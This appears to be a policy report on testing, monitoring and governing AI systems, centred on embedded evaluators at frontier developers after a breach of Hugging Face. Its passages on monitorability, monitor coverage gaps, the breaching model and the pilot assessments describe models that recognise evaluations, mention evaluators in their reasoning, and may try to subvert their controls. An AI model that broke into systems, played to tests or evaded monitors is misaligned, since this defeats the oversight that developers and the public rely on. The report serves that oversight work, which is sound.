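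Cases in which monitoring caught a fault and led to a repair are hard to find in the literature. Two of the clearest are Canvas Medical's correction of the speaker mix-up and the changes AISI made after its July security alert. One person interviewed by Owens and colleagues described a more routine example. That person's team calculates how far a model's predictions have drifted, allows for patterns such as the difference between Mondays and Fridays, and tries retraining the model when the drift passes a threshold. The interviewee gave no figures on whether patients benefited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, concludes that direct evidence on live monitoring of clinical AI is still limited.

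### What makes an agent monitorable

Even complete logs may not be enough to catch what testing missed in frontier agents. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses an earlier definition: how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm.

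The second definition makes it clearer that an agent can be monitorable in one respect but not in another. Suppose an agent deletes a file while tidying a hospital's records. Staff can tell from the log of its commands that it did so, but they may need its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, to find out why.

Monitorability is also different from monitoring. If an agent would be easy to monitor but nobody is assigned to the job, the developer can solve the problem by hiring reviewers. Hiring more reviewers won't help a large team whose records don't contain what it needs.

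*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK institute expected. OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

This weakens the argument that monitoring can compensate for poor tests, because a monitor that worked well on last year's model may work less well on the next one. Developers therefore have to re-evaluate their monitors with each new model, just as they repeat their tests. Rao and colleagues also cite a proposal that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax," meaning slightly less capable models or higher computing costs, to keep their models monitorable. A developer that accepts this tax while its rivals don't is at a competitive disadvantage, much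 like one that pauses alone.

### Planting faults and publishing the results

Organisations could answer much of this question by publishing how many deliberately planted faults their monitoring catches. Hospital laboratories already do something similar when they run samples of known value through their machines. For the triage assistant, somebody outside the monitoring team could write 100 fictitious cases, each with a proposed triage level that is plainly too low, and feed them to the monitor without warning the staff who read its alerts. The cases would have to stay out of the queue for real patients. If the staff caught 90, the true catch rate for faults of this kind would probably be between about 82% and 95%.

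Anyone who publishes a detection rate should also report the kinds of fault, the version of the system, the number of false alarms and how long each detection took. Detection time matters because catching 90% of faults within an hour protects patients far better than catching 90% within a month.

Planted faults test monitoring only on problems that people have thought of. A second, independent search of real cases helps to cover the rest. Suppose monitoring finds 60 faults in a year, a random review of patients' records finds 40, and 20 faults appear in both sets. Monitoring caught 20 of the review's 40 faults, so its catch rate is about 50%, and the total number of faults is around 60 / 0.5 = 120. If both methods tend to find the same obvious faults, the real total is higher and the real catch rate is lower.

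Frontier developers have begun to do parts of this. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests of the company's monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitoring. Hobbhahn's company, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot towards this with OpenAI. Apollo would gain business if developers adopted the idea, but specific claims are easier for anyone to check than a general assurance that monitoring is in place.

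One of the proposed claims is that monitors cover every setting in which the developer uses its models internally. Coverage deserves as much attention as the catch rate. If faults are spread evenly across a company's systems, a monitor that covers 60% of the systems and catches 95% of the faults in them will catch only 57% of all faults. The model that broke into Hugging Face was among those that OpenAI was not monitoring.

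## Which institutions own each function, and who should

The groups that know most about an AI system seldom have legal power over it. The table below shows who usually does what. It uses Vadlamani and colleagues' terms for the typical level of access where they give one. White-box access lets an auditor see a model's internals and training, black-box access only lets the auditor try inputs and read outputs, and grey-box access falls in between.

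| Group | Evaluation | Monitoring | Governance | Access | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Run most tests before release | Track internal use and use of hosted models | Set thresholds and decide on release | White-box | Can change or withdraw a hosted model |
| Deployers | Test a product on their own cases | Compare its outputs with what happened later | Decide whether and how to use it | Own records, often little of the model | Can stop using it; contracts bind the supplier |
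| Third-party assessors | Test models and check claims | Test the developer's monitors | Report to the company and the public | Grey-box, by agreement | None |
| State testing institutes | Test frontier models, often for security risks | Study incidents | Advise governments and publish guidance | Grey-box, mostly by agreement | None for the UK's institute |
| Regulators | Require tests, and sometimes run them | Receive incident reports | Set and enforce duties | Grey-box or white-box | Can demand documents and changes, and seek fines |
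| Standards bodies | Write test methods | Write rules for logs and reports | Write management standards | None needed | None, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
| Researchers | Test public models | Collect and study incidents | Inform public debate | Black-box | None |
| Users | Try out a product informally | Report failures | Complain or switch products | Black-box | Little, apart from going to court |

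The roles overlap. A hospital that retrains an open-weight model on its own records becomes partly a developer, and NIST both writes standards and houses the US testing institute.

That institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026. It evaluates commercial models with national security in mind, but the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, also wants it to promote American AI and resist burdensome foreign rules. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models and does research but doesn't regulate. The European Union's AI Office belongs to the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's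 rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and call for changes, so it has the strongest legal position of the three.

In their report for NIST, Rao and colleagues left open who should monitor a system after release. For the triage assistant, the hospital and the vendor can sensibly divide monitoring according to the records each holds, as long as their contract states who responds to an alert and how fast.

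Responsibility is harder to assign for frontier models, because the same company may build a model, run it and use it for its own research, with no customer able to notice a fault. The competing proposals are to leave the work to developers, give it to the state, or send independent assessors into the companies.

### Developers

A developer can see more of its model than anyone else, and can act on a finding the same day. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff saw new kinds of failure, which existing tests had not captured, during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. They paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control over the model before restoring limited access. An outside body would have needed permission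 for most of these steps, and perhaps weeks to learn how the system worked.

Leaving testing and monitoring with developers also keeps responsibility clear. If a state institute or a private assessor approves a model that later does harm, the developer can use the approval as an excuse, which it couldn't do if it were responsible for the testing and monitoring itself.

The company is judging itself and can miss serious failures. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day its security staff connected the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI's own models. It had learned from the failures it noticed but missed a much worse one. A company also largely controls which failures the public hears about, and an employee who finds a problem may report to the manager whose launch the problem would delay.

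The dispute is over who should check developers' testing and monitoring of their own models, and what should happen if the checker disagrees with the developer. Hardly anyone wants developers to stop doing this work themselves.

### State bodies

The best argument for having the state evaluate models is that it answers to the public and has no model to sell. It can also use secret information. An intelligence service may know which attacks a hostile government is planning, and weapons scientists know which steps in building a weapon are hard. A private assessor without that knowledge may test for the wrong ability. A state body can also compare rival companies' models without any company revealing its secrets to the others.

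AISI's record gives this argument some support. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before deployment and recruited excellent technical staff at lower salaries than companies pay. Several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, and since September it has also depended on the US government's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House asked frontier developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. A legal right to test models would help, but it would require new legislation, and a British law might do little if a company's own government had asked it to refuse.

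Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should do more than test models before release. It could help define what private assessors must be able to do before they work on critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that qualify. The state would then control the quality of testing without having to do all of it. Ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate, because this work goes beyond its remit as a research body.

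Even a body with legal powers can have conflicting interests. CAISI's task of promoting American AI is in tension with publishing a damaging result about an American company. A government that relies on a model for defence may also prefer not to disclose its faults. These conflicts are reasons to have more than one body checking models. The AI Office could face them too if member states come to see a European developer as a national champion.

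### Assessors who work inside the company

Outside assessors have usually had little time with a model and seen little of the company developing it. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and could read the model's chain of thought on only two of those days. Models also increasingly recognise such tests. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, a model called Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought." Argon misbehaved less than its predecessors, but it mentioned being tested so often that Apollo had less confidence in the improvement.

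Longer tests of the finished model would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. An assessor who only questions the model can't learn whether the company's monitors cover every use or what staff do when an alert arrives.

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank GovAI, makes the case for this approach. Assessors on the premises can use sensitive systems under stronger physical security than remote assessors could. When something surprises them, they can ask the engineer who built the system. If they already know the company's systems when an incident happens,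 they can start investigating at once. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspectors.

Two early trials had mixed results. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

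### The promises of September 2026

As details of the Hugging Face breach emerged, company leaders began to promise more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues describe statements by xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella only as general support.

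More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed these statements, and one by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, but listed conditions for making the assessments credible. Under these conditions, assessors would have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. They would control what they publish, and their pay would not depend on what they find. Companies would not retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions. Each company would also host several organisations and let them explain where they disagree.

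Apollo Research then proposed, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that the developer make specific claims about safety and that the assessor try to verify or refute each one and report publicly. OpenAI had already said that a claim should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff kept to the conditions.

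Apollo is most concerned with subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
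3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect reasoning that led to it.

The claims depend on one another. A record of internal use that shows no subversion is weak evidence if the monitors can't detect subversive reasoning, and a clean test result counts for less if training rewarded subversion. Because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, monika_j and Hobbhahn add a claim that the monitors themselves can be trusted.

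A claims-based method has the advantage that it can produce a definite failure. Its weakness is that the developer chooses the claims, so an assessor who checks only those may miss a danger that nobody thought to mention. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be able to look more widely for such "unknown unknowns."

### The pilot at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the best-documented of the larger projects. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

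The wording has changed slightly since October, when Apollo's claim was that tests suggest a model has no tendency towards subversion. The pilot's question is whether tests can elicit that tendency. This is easier to answer but less informative, because a model that recognises the tests could pass them and still have the tendency.

Charnock and colleagues had identified seven design questions for any embedded assessment. The pilot's terms fall short of their recommendations on several.

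| Design question | GovAI's recommendation | Apollo's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and model alignment | Whether models try to subvert their developer |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with a comparable employee's access | From selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
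| How long does it last? | Without a fixed end | Four months |
| When does it take place? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | In one agreed period |
| What terms apply? | Terms on access, security, independence and legal protection, agreed in advance | Agreed limits, which Apollo may explain publicly |
| What do assessors publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter | Two reports, subject to requests for redactions |
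| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | In Transluce's parallel pilot, a board committee gets the full findings |

GovAI asks for continuous work and at least quarterly reports because frontier models change quickly. An assessor who leaves after four months can't check whether the company's fixes still work on the next model.

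Access to employees is the most disputed term. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

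Another rule limits how Apollo can use the conversations it does have with OpenAI employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Companies have a fair reason to want some rule like this, since a junior engineer may be mistaken. But the rule also lets OpenAI block a true statement that Apollo can't prove independently.

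Apollo has said the terms don't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, its head of research, also complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." With access that narrow, Apollo might be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models attempt subversion or whether the company would notice.

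The three other agreements differ a good deal:

- METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run, which gives it a better chance of finding problems that no claim mentions.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and the two expect a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.
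- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that is a fair description of a project whose main audience is the client.

Mowshowitz judges the programme a welcome, voluntary step by OpenAI that still breaks Altman's promise. That seems right. Apollo's six people will have far more time and material than Apollo had for its three-day test, and the public will at least learn what the six could not examine. But unlike employees, they will be limited to an approved list of colleagues and have no access to ordinary messages.

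### Why access is not evidence

Even full access would not make an assessment reliable. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) makes this objection and asks how to make the results useful now that companies have promised access. An assessor can spend months at a company, read whatever staff hand over, and form a favourable impression that proves very little.

A random sample of records can support the claim that models rarely attempted subversion during internal use, but not that they never did. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company's agents completed 10 million tasks last year, and the assessor reads the records of 30,000 chosen at random and finds no attempt. By the same calculation as for the medicines assistant, the true rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, which still allows up to 1,000 attempts in the year. If the assessor would recognise only half of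 the attempts in the records, the limit rises to 2,000.

If the company picked the 30,000 tasks, the assessor would have read just as many records with just as much access, but would know almost nothing about the other 9.97 million. The same is true of an assessor who reads only the tasks the company's monitor flagged, unless somebody has measured what the monitor misses.

Access produces evidence when the assessor chooses what to examine and decides beforehand what result would count against the claim. The report must then show how the assessor reached the conclusion and which requests the company refused. Transluce's terms are good on refusals because it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues would go further and have the developer grant any request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which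 it must explain to the assessor.

Reports also need to be comparable. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site, says that developers, private assessors, public agencies and independent researchers have different interests and therefore disclose information differently. It proposes common principles. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can at least compare its independence with that of other assessors that use it.

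### Payment, capture and secrecy

An assessor that depends on a company for money has a reason to judge it leniently. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Working without payment protects Transluce's independence, but somebody else has to pay the salaries, and donors may not want to fund permanent teams at several of the world's richest companies.

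The open letter suggests banning payment that depends on the findings. That deals with the crudest form of the problem, but a developer can still decide whom to invite back. The signatories therefore also want funding that would continue after an unflattering report. One model is US bank supervision, in which national banks pay fees to the OCC and can't withhold them over an examiner's findings. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund, which a body they don't control could use to hire assessors.

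Capture means that a checker gradually comes to serve the interests of the organisation it checks. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who share an office for months make friends, learn to see problems as their hosts do, and may hope for a job there. The assessors' market value adds to the temptation. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

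Several rules can reduce the risk. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods mainly to protect trade secrets. But an assessor who is temporarily barred from working for a rival may still hope for a job with the host, so a rule meant to address that conflict would have to cover the host as well.

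Control over who gets access also matters. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate reasons to reject someone, but a company could use the same power to exclude a persistent critic, and outsiders might never find out.

Confidentiality limits what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce is more restricted because it can't publish results about any internal-only model, though it will work with at least one. The public report will therefore leave out the kind of model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's board committee on safety and security, which has a duty of oversight, will receive the unredacted findings.

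OpenAI also wants companies to have time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This is plainly right for security flaws, because publishing early would help attackers. The delay is harder to justify when assessors find that managers ignored an alert, because no outsider could exploit that finding.

### Too few assessors

One METR employee found real faults in three weeks at Anthropic, so small teams can be useful. Apollo's pilot is much larger, at about 100 person-weeks if all six people work full-time. But it covers only one company and, according to Meinke, only a small part of one model's training.

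If five companies each hosted continuous assessments in GovAI's three areas, and each assessment needed a team the size of Apollo's, the work would take 90 full-time specialists. They would have to understand how developers train and monitor frontier models, and most people who understand this probably work for the developers. Having several organisations at each company, as the open letter calls for, would require even more specialists.

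AI can do some of the reading, but METR and Redwood's experience at OpenAI shows the risk of relying on it too soon. Assessors might also have to use the developer's own models to search for evidence against the developer. A shortage of assessors is a reason to start with the most dangerous companies and training runs, and to concentrate on checks that other teams can reuse. The shortage also strengthens the case for state support, because a government can pay to train assessors whom no single company would fund.

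### Who can stop a system

Developers have the most direct power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model, unless they have published its weights. OpenAI used this power when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has postponed its next large training run until at least January 2027. A deployer can protect its own users by switching a system off, but the model stays available to everyone else.

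Regulators' powers depend on the law. The AI Office can call for measures against a general-purpose model that breaks the rules or poses a serious systemic risk. California's Attorney General can seek penalties after a violation of SB 53, but this does not include the power to approve releases. AISI can warn ministers and the public but cannot stop a release.

Some rules now require AI companies to use outside auditors or evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The European Union's Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified external evaluators test their models. These rules don't by themselves oblige a company to accept an evaluator's conclusion about whether a model is safe enough.

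The embedded assessors at OpenAI have no announced power to halt anything. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the matter to executives and then to the board committee, and it can raise concerns with the committee directly. A government inspector in a meat plant, by contrast, can stop production by withholding the inspection that the law requires. Apollo warns in its principles that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development.

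Publishing findings gives them some influence. NPR reports that an outside assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own development led to calls for new regulation. But publicity works slowly, and only for findings that the assessor is allowed to publish.

GovAI's proposal relies on making findings awkward to ignore rather than on giving the assessor a veto. A named senior employee would be accountable for reviewing each finding, and unresolved concerns would go to the board. The company would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and how, then report on its progress. Particularly serious concerns would eventually go to a government body if the other routes failed.

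There are good reasons not to give assessors binding power over a company. A private organisation with six people on site is not accountable to voters, and a company that had to obey its assessors would try even harder to pick lenient ones. It would be better to separate the finding from the decision. A serious finding would automatically pause the run or the release, and a board committee or public authority would then have to give written reasons for letting it continue.

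Developers could adopt the first half of this without waiting for a new law, by writing it into their safety frameworks. Under SB 53, California could then hold a large developer to that commitment for as long as it remained in the framework. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic already makes its researchers wait 14 days before they can use a newly trained frontier model. An embedded assessor could examine the model during that time, provided Anthropic agreed to wait longer if the assessor found something serious.
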